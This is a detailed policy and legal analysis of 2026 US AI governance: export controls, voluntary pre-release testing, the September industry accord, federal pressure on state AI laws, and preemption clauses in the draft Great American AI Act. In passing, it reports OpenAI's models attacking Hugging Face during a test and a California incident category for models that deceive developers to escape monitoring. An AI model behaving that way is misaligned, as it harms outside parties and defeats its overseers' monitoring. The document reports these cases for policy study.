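Export controls let the government act quickly, which would be valuable if it learned that a foreign intelligence service was about to use a model in an attack. They work poorly against most other dangers because they distinguish users by nationality. Most foreign users are harmless, and an American criminal could do as much damage with a model as a foreign criminal could.

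Anthropic later returned to the market with a newer version. Its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes Fable 5.2 as generally available, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with weaker safeguards. This arrangement limits access by what a user might do with the model, which suits the danger better than a rule based on citizenship.

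### Whether the system amounts to licensing

By mid-October the administration had still not published its framework for testing models before release. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the framework a "de facto" licensing system and asked which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether developers can still share models with other governments. The last question matters for safety as well as diplomacy, because Britain's better-funded testing body might find dangers that the American one misses.

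The law does not require developers to get a license, or advance permission, to release a model. But they have seen the Commerce Department force a model off the market, and they know that courts would review a similar decision only narrowly. A cautious developer might therefore wait for officials to approve a release.

The June order does little to rule this out. It prohibits reading the frontier section as authority for licensing, but that prohibition applies only to that section. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under existing law, so the department can still use export controls against a developer that ignores the voluntary system.

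The administration rejects the comparison with licensing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the June order emphasizes that the order authorizes no licensing, clearance or permit requirement. The order also limits early access to 30 days. The Fable 5 case alone does not show that officials would punish every developer that declined to take part.

The best test of whether the system is voluntary would be how officials responded if a developer released a covered model without offering it to the government first. The system would be voluntary in practice if they did nothing, but much like licensing if they restricted the model for that reason. Until the administration publishes the framework, other developers and the public can't tell which they would do.

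An informal licensing system could be worse for developers than a formal one. A licensing statute would normally set criteria and a deadline, require officials to explain a refusal, and let the applicant appeal. A startup that builds a model good at finding software flaws can ask officials whether the model is covered, but it can't check the classified test and may not know what happens if it disagrees with the answer.

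Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. That reason does not justify hiding who makes the decisions, how long the decisions take or how to object to them.

### The September accord and the deadline for auditors

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order that made "super intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order gives developers no new duties.

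The same day, President Trump signed a separate agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reported that the accord was voluntary and "morally binding," and left room for future legislation. The companies promised to set up technical safety controls, monitor their models internally, hire independent auditors and have their boards oversee the work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

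President Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new Super Intelligence* (2026) reported that Clayton would lead the task force, which would report to the president and his chief of staff. Its other members include the chairman of the FTC and the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

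In early December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates for the promises, which Stan (2026) listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

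A company could meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract, and Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The developers will also hire the auditors themselves, which creates the same incentive for leniency that Bullock criticized in Illinois. Still, the accord could provide useful experience before the Illinois audits begin in 2028 if companies let their auditors publish what they find.

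The companies cannot be fined just for missing a deadline, but the FTC could treat a false public claim of compliance as a deceptive business practice. California might also be able to enforce some of the promises. If a developer included the audit in the safety framework that SB 53 requires and then failed to carry it out, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty.

AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) described a stricter federal rule that made reporting AI security incidents mandatory from October 9, though the penalties were unclear. This is weak evidence of a binding duty. A month later, ABC News still described the industry as "largely entrusted to police itself" and reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the accord.

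### Why the administration prefers agreements

The administration argues that private companies lead the world in AI and that government should be their partner. In its view, heavy regulation would slow innovation and weaken the country against foreign rivals. It also wants new models to reach the people defending computer networks quickly, and a long approval process could delay that. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

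Agreements also have practical advantages. Developers know their models better than officials do and may share more when they are not preparing for a lawsuit. Officials can revise a voluntary test within weeks as models improve, while a formal federal rule often takes more than a year.

These advantages depend on the companies' continued cooperation, which is likely to be weakest when safety is expensive. A developer that is about to lose customers has a stronger reason to refuse a 30-day delay than one that is ahead of its rivals. A law would also protect a careful company from being undercut by a less careful competitor.

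Under the June order, officials help choose which organizations receive powerful models early, although the administration also says it does not pick winners and losers. A bank that gets a model early can repair its systems before a competitor can. Publishing the selection criteria would help show that officials chose partners for security reasons rather than political connections.

### Speed, secrecy and permanence

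The federal government can do things that no state can. NSA specialists can compare a model's abilities with classified information about foreign hackers, the Commerce Department can restrict exports nationwide, and federal officials can warn companies that run power grids and banks in every state. But the testing center needs more money and steadier leadership to use these advantages well.

The arrangement is much weaker on accountability. ABC News contrasted it with federal car safety, where researchers crash cars into walls, share the data with the public and set national standards. Officials could publish whether they tested a model, what kinds of danger they looked for, and whether the developer fixed the problems they found, even if they could not safely publish every detail of how the model helped plan a cyberattack.

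Most of the arrangement could also disappear quickly. On the first day in office, a new president could disband the task force and revoke the June order, as President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order. The companies could abandon the accord. Export controls would remain, however, because Congress put them in a statute. A president who disliked safety testing could therefore end it and still keep the power to force a model off the market.

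A temporary federal testing arrangement has some benefits while officials are still learning how to test models, since a poorly designed statute could be hard to repeal. But it is a poor reason to preempt state law permanently. If Congress overrode California's SB 53 because federal testing existed, and a later president ended that testing, developers might have no enforceable safety duties at either level.

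### What federal testing leaves out

The federal arrangement covers few of the ways most people encounter AI. The classified test measures cyber capabilities, so it can't show whether a hiring program rejects older applicants or a companion chatbot encourages a child to self-harm. The September accord might lead a company to look for some of these problems, but it gives applicants or parents no right to an explanation or compensation. They still depend on state law and older federal laws against discrimination and deception.

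Most AI companies are also outside the accord. A small firm that builds tenant-screening software on a model from OpenAI has made none of the promises that OpenAI made. Even if the model passed every federal test, the firm could give it inaccurate eviction records, and a landlord could reject someone because of them.

The June order also leaves a gap before release, because a developer may use a covered model internally for months before giving it to trusted partners, when the period of government access ends. Internal use can cause harm outside the company. OpenAI's models, for example, attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. SB 53 makes large developers report to California on the risks of internal use, but the June order requires no such reports.

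## Federal pressure on states without an act of Congress

President Trump has also used an executive order against state AI laws. Such an order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot preempt a state law or excuse a company from obeying one. A president who acts without Congress must therefore work indirectly, through lawsuits, conditions on federal grants, and new interpretations of statutes that federal agencies already enforce.

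Trump tried all of these tools in Executive Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets a policy of "minimally burdensome" national rules and directs agencies to act against state laws that conflict with it. This standard is political rather than legal, so a state law can fail to meet it and still be valid. Each tool therefore needs its own legal basis.

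| Tool | Deadline | Situation by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | January 10, 2026 | Set up on January 9; the Justice Department has supported two lawsuits by xAI |
| Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Deadline missed; no list known |
| Conditions on broadband grants | March 11, 2026 | Deadline missed; no state known to have lost money |
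| Conditions on other grants | None | No state known to have lost money |
| Federal Communications Commission disclosure standard | To begin the process within 90 days of the Commerce list | No standard in force |
| FTC statement on deception | March 11, 2026 | Proposal published in July |

### Lawsuits against states

The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order suggests arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, but it lets the attorney general use other arguments.

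In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) expected both arguments to fail against the best-known state laws. The commerce argument has been hard to win since the Supreme Court's decision on California's pork rules, and the preemption argument depends on federal AI regulations, which were few. Companies could have brought such cases themselves, but Bullock knew of none that had sued over the most prominent laws on that ground.

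A leaked draft of the order had criticized California's SB 53 by name, but the signed version did not mention it. Bullock then lowered his estimate that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable." There is no known federal lawsuit against the law.

As of December 2026, the Justice Department does not appear to have filed its own lawsuit against a state AI law. It has supported two lawsuits by xAI, one against Colorado and one against Minnesota, but neither concerned a law on frontier models.

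The Justice Department created another AI task force in November 2026 for a different purpose. It coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and works with the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

### xAI's case against Colorado

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the state's 2024 law on AI discrimination was due to take effect. The Justice Department then intervened on the company's side, which made it a party to the case, *xAI v. Weiser*. It relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, under which a state needs very strong reasons to treat people differently by race. The argument was that Colorado could not push companies into adjusting their systems' results by race, which the state would not be allowed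 to do itself. The law also exempted AI used to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination, which made it easier to portray as favoring some groups.

Colorado could fairly answer that the law required companies to take reasonable care, not to produce equal results for every group. Bullock had also pointed out that the law covered only "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact. A lender could comply by removing a data source that underestimated some applicants' income, without considering anyone's race in its decisions. The harder case would be a company that found a disparity, could not find a flaw that caused it, and feared liability unless it changed the results.

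No court ruled on whether the duties xAI challenged violated equal protection. The two sides agreed to pause enforcement, the court approved the pause, and the legislature replaced the law with the narrower SB 189, which removed those duties.

The administration can claim some credit for Colorado's decision to weaken its law, since the lawsuit put pressure on the state shortly before the deadline. But Colorado's governor had wanted changes since 2024, so the state might well have made them anyway.

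### The Minnesota ban on fake nude images

The Justice Department played a smaller role in Minnesota. On August 18 it filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without joining the case (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law immediately, but it argued that the law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry.

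A state law is not invalid just because it goes further than federal law, unless Congress has set a ceiling. The ban was also a poor example of one party imposing its ideology on AI companies, because legislators had passed it by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office.

The district judge refused to block the law in September, and xAI appealed. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota's AI 'nudification' law for now* (2026) reported that the Eighth Circuit halted the ban on October 2 while the lawsuit continued. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It is therefore impossible to tell whether the Justice Department's filing influenced the court. The order also did not resolve xAI's main claim, that the ban violates the First Amendment.

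### The list of onerous laws and the threat to grants

The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of onerous state AI laws by March 11, 2026. The list had to include at least the laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and those that may violate the Constitution by forcing companies to disclose information. It would have no legal force by itself, but it would guide the lawsuits, determine which states could lose certain grants, and start the timetable for a federal disclosure standard.

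Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on April 24 that agencies had not completed or announced three steps due on March 11, including the department's list. No list is known to have been published since. Without one, states can't tell which of their laws the administration considers onerous.

The largest identifiable threat was to broadband money. Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) program in 2021 to extend high-speed internet access. Some of the money builds networks, and states had planned to spend the rest, called non-deployment funds, on other purposes. The order directs the Commerce Department to deny non-deployment funds to states with onerous AI laws "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." Bullock cited an estimate that these funds would exceed $21 billion. That would average about $375 million for each of the 56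 states and territories in the program, though the actual shares differ widely.

The administration's legal theory is that a patchwork of AI laws would undermine broadband projects and the AI services that depend on fast networks. Bullock found this hard to take seriously, because a law requiring AI companies to publish safety plans has almost no effect on laying cable. The main objection is that Congress set a formula for distributing the broadband money and did not let the department withhold it for unrelated reasons. States could also argue that the funding condition is unconstitutionally coercive.

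A state that sued could still lose, because the broadband statute exempts these funding decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a state could not easily challenge one as arbitrary. In lawsuits under the statute, a court generally may overturn a decision only if it resulted from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might avoid that limit by arguing that the department exceeded its authority altogether, but courts accept such arguments only in narrow circumstances.

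The order also directs every agency to consider similar conditions for its discretionary grants, those for which the agency has some choice over who receives money. A state that already had an AI law might have to sign an agreement not to enforce it while receiving the grant. Federal grants to state and local governments total about a trillion dollars a year, and Bullock estimated that more than a quarter of that is discretionary. He expected most of these grants to be safe from such conditions, because Congress had not intended agencies to use them against state AI laws. But some statutes give agencies so much freedom that a condition might survive a legal challenge.

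A threat to federal funding can deter a state from legislating even if no agency carries it out. Suppose a state expects $375 million and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing the money if it passes a new AI law. The expected loss is $37.5 million, which may be enough to stop a legislature from passing a bill with modest benefits. Even a state confident of winning in court might have to wait years for the money.

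### A disclosure standard from the communications regulator

The order asks the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies and broadcasters, to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would preempt conflicting state laws, probably including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

Preemption by the FCC has the weakest legal basis of these tools. The FCC's authority comes mainly from the Communications Act, and its chairman, Brendan Carr, said the commission was "taking a look" at whether that act covers AI. But the act lets the FCC regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. Bullock recounts that even Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption, called the idea "a Quixotic exercise in futility."

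The FCC's 90-day deadline for starting the process runs from publication of the Commerce Department's list, so there is no deadline if the list is never published. This is unfortunate for anyone who wants federal rules to replace state ones, because the FCC standard is the part of the order most likely to give companies new federal duties.

### State rules said to compel deception

The FTC had until March 11 to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The FTC (2026) voted 2-0 to publish a proposed statement and accepted comments until July 31.

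Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out the commission's reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies have led customers to expect accurate answers that serve the customers' own goals.
2. A company that secretly steers its model toward a different goal, such as an ideological one, deceives those customers. Ordinary errors caused by the technology's limits do not count as deception.
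3. A company cannot excuse the deception by showing that it was trying to obey a state law.
4. Federal law therefore preempts a state law to the extent that it requires such deception.

The last step is weak because a company can usually avoid deception by telling customers what it does. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and it adjusts the rankings to reduce the risk of liability for discrimination in Colorado. The FTC could call it deceptive to hide the adjustment from employers, but the company may be able to obey both governments by explaining the adjustment clearly.

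The FTC could reply that some adjustments are too complicated to explain fully, so a state law that encourages them obstructs the purpose of federal law. Arnold & Porter considered this argument available but untested. The proposal also leaves companies unsure how prominent an explanation must be. A sentence buried in the terms of service might not be enough.

Other critics question the commission's authority. Bullock found no earlier case in which the FTC had used its ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left alone, and that it would violate the First Amendment by deciding which AI outputs are accurate enough.

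Colorado was again the main example. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted that the state had already repealed the law at the center of the dispute. But the proposal also criticized the replacement because it might still make AI companies liable for discrimination caused by their customers.

A policy statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself, even in final form. But a company could cite it when suing a state, and the FTC could investigate companies that follow state law without adequate disclosure. Until a court rules on the theory, the statement would add to the legal uncertainty that the executive order was supposed to reduce.

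### The case for acting without Congress

Supporters think the states are doing damage now and that the country can't wait for Congress. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, members of Congress urged the Commerce Department to consider how conflicting state rules threaten American leadership in AI. They warned that the United States could otherwise lose that lead, along with future growth, to the Chinese Communist Party. They also argued that generally applicable laws already protect consumers from many of AI's risks. Start-ups are a particular concern in the order.

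The order's defenders can also argue that it respects the limits on presidential power. It requires agencies to follow existing law, and judges still decide whether a state law is valid. If a state has passed an unconstitutional law, a federal challenge may help a small company that cannot afford to sue. The order also requested a legislative proposal, which had to preserve otherwise lawful state protections for children and states' rules on their own use of AI.

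These are good answers to the charge that the president tried to abolish state laws by decree. They are less convincing about the grants, because a state with a valid law could still lose money or have to sue for it. The exemption for children's safety applies only to the proposal for Congress, not to the lawsuits or the grant conditions.

### Pressure on state legislatures

Bullock expected that the threat to grants would influence state legislatures more than any other part of the order, especially in states run by Republicans. He quoted two conservative commentators, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who had warned during the 2025 moratorium debate that small conservative states with large rural populations need broadband money, while California and New York can do without it. Republican governors and legislators also have a political reason to avoid a fight with a Republican president.

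If they were right, the order would serve its own goals poorly. Supporters of preemption complain most about large Democratic states, whose rules can shape products sold nationwide. But the pressure would be strongest on smaller states, whose laws companies can more easily accommodate or avoid.

The evidence that federal pressure has reduced state AI legislation is modest. Brennen found that 29 states had enacted AI laws by mid-2026 and thought federal pressure might have limited that number. But the number of new laws had fallen by only about a tenth from the year before, and part of that drop may have occurred because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular legislative session in even-numbered years.

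It is also hard to tell why a particular bill failed or became weaker. Levy reported that six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI but had turned from broad bills to narrower ones. Federal pressure could explain part of the shift to narrower bills, and the order's favorable words about protecting children may have made chatbot bills seem safer. But businesses were also lobbying against broad bills, and Colorado's experience had shown legislators that such laws could be hard to carry out. A private White House warning to a governor might also leave no public trace.

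The order did not deter the states that matter most for frontier models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after President Trump signed the order. Illinois followed with a stricter law in July 2026, and by November California was considering tougher rules.

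## Writing a preemption clause

An executive order cannot preempt state AI laws, so people who want to displace them need Congress to pass a preemption clause. A few words in that clause can determine how many state laws survive. Supporters of preemption also see the need for careful wording. A 2025 House bill critical of divergent state rules included a finding that federal preemption "should precisely define its scope," according to the text on congress.wiki.

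The drafter of a preemption clause has to choose the phrase that triggers preemption, the subject it applies to, the exceptions and the expiry date. The drafter must also decide whether states may set stricter rules than the federal one, and whether a federal duty will replace each preempted state duty. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 is useful for studying these choices, because commentators who have read its clause closely still disagree about which laws it would preempt.

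### The trigger phrase

"Relating to" is very broad. As Bullock explains, it preempts any state law that refers to the subject or has a connection with it. "Expressly regulates," which Congress used in its 2003 law on commercial email, is much narrower. It preempts a state law only if that law's text names and regulates the subject. The draft act's phrase, "specifically regulating," falls between the two. Bullock found it in no existing preemption statute, so no court has settled its meaning.

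Suppose Congress wanted to preempt state laws on the development of AI models. Its choice of phrase would decide which of these three imaginary laws it preempted:

| Imaginary state law | "Relating to" | "Specifically regulating" | "Expressly regulates" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tax credit for companies that train models in the state | Yes | No | No |
| A ban on selling any chatbot that can encourage suicide | Yes | Disputed | No |
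| A rule on what data a company may use to train a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chatbot law is difficult because it regulates sales, but a company might have to train its model differently to obey it. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). A federal statute barred states from adding requirements for how slaughterhouses operate. California had prohibited slaughterhouses from butchering pigs that could not walk and banned the sale of meat from those pigs. The state defended the second rule as a regulation of sales.

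The Court unanimously rejected that defense. It reasoned that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses," because a slaughterhouse could obey it only by changing how it handled the pigs. If the defense had succeeded, a state could have imposed any rule it liked on slaughterhouses by writing it as a ban on selling the meat. The Court later let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs in *Ross*, but the producers in that case relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, not a federal preemption clause.

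Bullock expects courts to read "specifically regulating" in much the same way. He thinks the draft act would probably preempt any state law that mainly regulates development, or that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop a model. He points out that courts deciding cases under the Clean Air Act and other federal statutes have also looked at what state laws do, although he concedes that the clauses in those statutes were broader.

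States would have an argument that California lacked, because the draft act expressly protects state laws on the "distribution, offering, or use" of AI products. A ban on selling dangerous chatbots seems to be such a law. A developer would reply that, on this reading, a state could rewrite any training rule as a ban on offering models trained differently. Congress could prevent this dispute by stating whether the act preempts a law on AI products that requires changes to the underlying model.

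The clause needs a second verb for what states may not do. The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from *enforcing* AI laws, so a legislature could have passed a law to take effect when the moratorium ended. Under the stricter draft act, no state may "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law of the forbidden kind, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). A company might argue that "establish" also bars states from passing a law during the preemption period to take effect afterwards.

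### The subject and the exceptions

The draft act preempts laws on the development of any AI *model*, which it defines as a set of learned weights. Development means what a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting training goals, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Neil Chilson concluded in *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* that the clause is extremely narrow, because most state laws apply to chatbots, hiring tools and other systems that companies build on models.

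But the definition could cover many more companies than the few that train frontier models, because small firms also fine-tune existing models, which means training them further on new data. A firm that fine-tuned an open model on its clients' past hiring decisions would be changing the weights before deployment. The draft might then protect that work from a state rule on training data, although the state could still regulate the finished hiring tool.

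The firm would also have almost no federal safety duties in return. The draft's preemption clause has no revenue threshold and is not limited to frontier developers. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft's duties apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $50 million, and the most demanding duties start at $500 million.

The words "prior to its deployment" cause another difficulty because companies keep changing models after release. If a company retrained a chatbot's model in response to complaints, a state could say the retraining happened after deployment, while the company could say it was developing a new model. According to Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, the boundary will become harder to maintain as AI agents begin to fine-tune themselves while they work.

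The draft's four exceptions, listed in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026), protect laws of general applicability, common law remedies, powers that the act itself gives states, and rules on activities after deployment. Trahan's office says the exceptions would preserve product liability claims and general laws on civil rights, labor, copyright and privacy.

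"General applicability" can be hard to apply. Suppose a state amends its employment discrimination law to require bias audits of automated hiring tools. The ban on discrimination applies to every employer, but the audit rule singles out software. Just Security noted that the White House framework, which uses the same exception, does not specify whether a court should consider the ban or the audit rule. The draft act partly resolves this, because its post-deployment exception would probably protect a requirement to audit hiring tools already in use.

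Relying on general law can also leave gaps. In lawsuits over suicides and violence, chatbot developers have argued that a chatbot is a service and so is not covered by product liability law. They have also denied owing a duty of care to users who turn to chatbots for therapy. If courts agree, a state would need an AI-specific law to close the gap, and the exception would not protect that law. Congress could avoid this by also preserving state laws that apply an existing general duty to AI.

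### How the main proposals differ

The 2025 moratorium had the broadest subject. It covered state laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, including laws on how people use them. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) described it as a ban on enforcing laws that specifically target AI, but the House text used only the word "regulating." The sponsors later added an exception for generally applicable laws and cut the moratorium from ten years to five.

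| Proposal | State laws covered | Duration | Federal duties in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Ten years, later five | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development and laws that place "undue burdens" on AI | No end date | Mainly on children's safety |
| Draft Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits for frontier developers |

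The White House framework took the phrase "undue burden" from dormant Commerce Clause cases, but Just Security found that it would work differently in a preemption clause. Under the *Pike* test, judges weigh a state law's burden against its local benefits, while under the framework they would consider only the burden on AI. A state rule restricting pricing software that helps competitors coordinate could therefore be preempted because it slows the use of AI, even if it saves consumers a lot of money.

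The framework is a set of recommendations, so Congress could define the burden and add a balancing test. The framework also lists subjects that states would keep authority over, including fraud, child safety, zoning and their own purchases of AI. But *Federal AI Preemption Sounds Simple But the Exceptions Won't Be* predicts disputes over what these subjects cover.

None of the three proposals in the table sets a federal floor. The draft act, for example, would preempt a state law on model development even if that law were stricter than the federal rule and a company could easily obey both. By contrast, reports describe Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, as a floor. A floor leaves companies with more rules to follow, but an error by Congress does less damage because states can still correct it.

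### Five state laws under the draft act

Bullock and Chilson reach different results when they apply the draft act to existing laws. They disagree mostly about laws that regulate AI products but may affect the models inside them.

| State law | Bullock's reading | Chilson's reading | Most likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on frontier safety | Preempted | Preempted | Mostly preempted |
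| California's AB 2013, on training data | Preempted | Partly preempted | Mostly preempted |
| Texas's TRAIGA, on harmful purposes | Preempted | Survives | Survives for most AI products, doubtful for model developers |
| Colorado's SB 189, on automated decisions | Preempted | Mostly survives | Mostly survives |
| Idaho's chatbot law | Uncertain | Survives | Survives |

#### California's two laws

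News reports disagreed about whether the draft would override SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner listed California's safety disclosure law and the Illinois bill among several state measures and wrote that the draft "would not override those laws." But Insurance Journal (2026) reported that, under the draft, states could not require companies to test models before release.

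The text supports the second report. The text bars states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate model development, and SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it assesses a model's dangers and decides whether to use the model. The Examiner was probably right about other measures it mentioned, such as New York's rule on AI in advertising, which applies to the use of AI.

The sponsors' wording may have caused some of the confusion. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) says the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and lists other laws that it would "preempt." The bill itself doesn't distinguish between federalizing and preempting, as Roll Call pointed out. Federalizing SB 53 would mean putting similar duties into federal law and making California's version unenforceable.

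California could still try to save parts of SB 53. Some of the incident reports it requires concern models already in use, and the draft protects state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment. A developer would reply that SB 53 is a single scheme for making models safe, which is the subject Congress meant to take over. The required safety frameworks would be the hardest part for California to defend.

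Bullock, Chilson and Trahan's office all think the draft would preempt at least part of AB 2013, California's law on training data. California could argue that the duty to disclose arises only when a developer offers a system to the public, but the information disclosed is about how the company built the model. Bullock and Chilson also think the draft could preempt some California privacy rules, such as one on using personal information to train automated decision systems.

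#### Texas and Colorado

Bullock treats TRAIGA's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material as a rule on development. Chilson replies that the ban applies to AI systems and that the Texas attorney general cannot seek civil penalties over a system nobody has deployed.

Chilson's reading works well for a company that builds an illegal product on someone else's model, but less well for one that fine-tunes its own model to produce such material, because the draft defines development to include choosing a model's fine-tuning objectives. Texas could still prosecute the second company under general criminal law, which the draft preserves.

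Colorado's SB 189 regulates automated tools that help make important decisions about people. Chilson rejects Bullock's view that the draft would almost certainly preempt the law, because most of the companies that SB 189 calls developers build software and do not train models. He acknowledges that the draft might protect some suppliers that train models for these tools. Chilson has the better argument, because Colorado could keep enforcing SB 189 against landlords and most software makers even if a court exempted a model developer.

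#### Idaho and a stricter version of its law

Idaho's chatbot law is the easiest of the five to save from preemption, because an operator can comply without retraining a model. Bullock thinks a court might still find that companies could realistically comply only through training. In *US Federal*, DLA Piper expects laws on companion bots to remain unaffected.

A stricter law could be preempted. If Idaho banned any chatbot capable of encouraging self-harm, a company could cite *National Meat* to argue that the ban was really a rule on training. Americans for Responsible Innovation fears that the draft would preempt many child safety laws for this reason. The group overstates the risk for laws like Idaho's, but its concern is reasonable for laws that require a particular result from the model.

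The sponsors read their clause more broadly than Chilson does in at least one case. Trahan's office says the clause would preempt part of California's SB 942, which requires large AI companies to mark the images, audio and video that their systems generate. Users generate that content after deployment, so Chilson's reading would seem to leave most of the rule in force. A court might give the office's document little weight, but it is a reason to doubt that the clause reaches only the frontier laws.

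### Replacing each state duty

In one-to-one preemption, federal law displaces only the state duties it replaces with federal ones. If Congress required incident reports but not audits, California would lose its reporting rule and Illinois would keep its audit requirement. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock gave the example of a federal law on whistleblowers and transparency that could preempt state laws on only those two subjects.

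Such a clause could bar states from requiring "a safety framework, incident report or audit that this act requires of the same developer." The phrase "of the same developer" would leave state duties on small developers in place if the act regulated only large ones.

Measured this way, the draft Great American AI Act replaces the main frontier duties but leaves several others without a federal counterpart:

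| State duty | Federal duty in the draft act |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks (California, New York and Illinois) | Yes, and the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality |
| Reports of critical incidents (all three) | Yes, with a different definition of an incident |
| Outside audits (Illinois) | Yes, every six months by federally licensed auditors |
| Filings on who owns the developer (New York and Illinois) | No |
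| An anonymous internal channel for employees (California and Illinois) | No |
| Public summaries of training data (AB 2013) | No |
| Marks on AI-generated content (part of SB 942) | No, only voluntary standards |

Some of the federal replacements are stronger than the state rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an incident can count as critical under the draft without causing actual harm. The federal definition might therefore have covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which California's emergency office did not consider reportable. But the draft leaves out California's category for models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring.

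The draft would protect whistleblowers less than SB 53 does, because it covers only reports of violations of federal law. It is unclear whether the draft would preempt California's protection, since a rule on how a company treats its employees may not specifically regulate model development. Bullock reported that Trahan's office might strengthen this part of the bill.

The sponsors chose not to replace AB 2013 because it applies to developers of every size, and they want to spare startups and open-source developers from publishing training data summaries. Congress can decide that nobody should have such a duty. Bullock accepts preemption without replacement if Congress decides this openly and about a narrow, well-understood subject. The draft clause is wider than that, because it would also remove state duties that nobody has yet proposed.

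Bullock called one-to-one preemption "a very reasonable compromise" and predicted that most AI safety advocates would drop their opposition if the sponsors clearly limited the clause to it. Companies would gain less from the compromise, because states could keep adding duties on subjects Congress had not covered.

### Future state laws

One-to-one preemption would still stop states from improving on the duties it covers, for example by setting a shorter deadline for incident reports. States would lose much more under the June draft. Bullock worries less about the existing laws it would preempt than about the laws states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as AI becomes more capable and its dangers harder to deny.

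California's November 2026 recommendations, for example, would limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The June draft would block this limit because it is plainly a rule on model development, even though the draft contains no similar federal limit. A one-to-one clause would allow it. California's proposal for independent testing would be harder to protect from preemption under either clause, because it overlaps with the federal audits.

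The effect of a preemption clause also depends on how broadly Congress defines the state laws it is replacing. Bullock suggested in 2025 that a federal package on frontier safety might justify preempting all state laws meant to make frontier development safer. Under a clause that broad, federal duties on frameworks and audits would be enough to block California's limit on AI that designs its successors. A clause that lists individual duties would leave states much more room to legislate.

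The sponsors reply that their framework could adapt without new state laws. The Commerce Department could raise the minimum quality of safety frameworks and update key definitions. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal duties so that, in the words of Trahan's office, "the federal government isn't a single point of failure." In the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the draft, said it would set one standard for developing models and still let states protect children.

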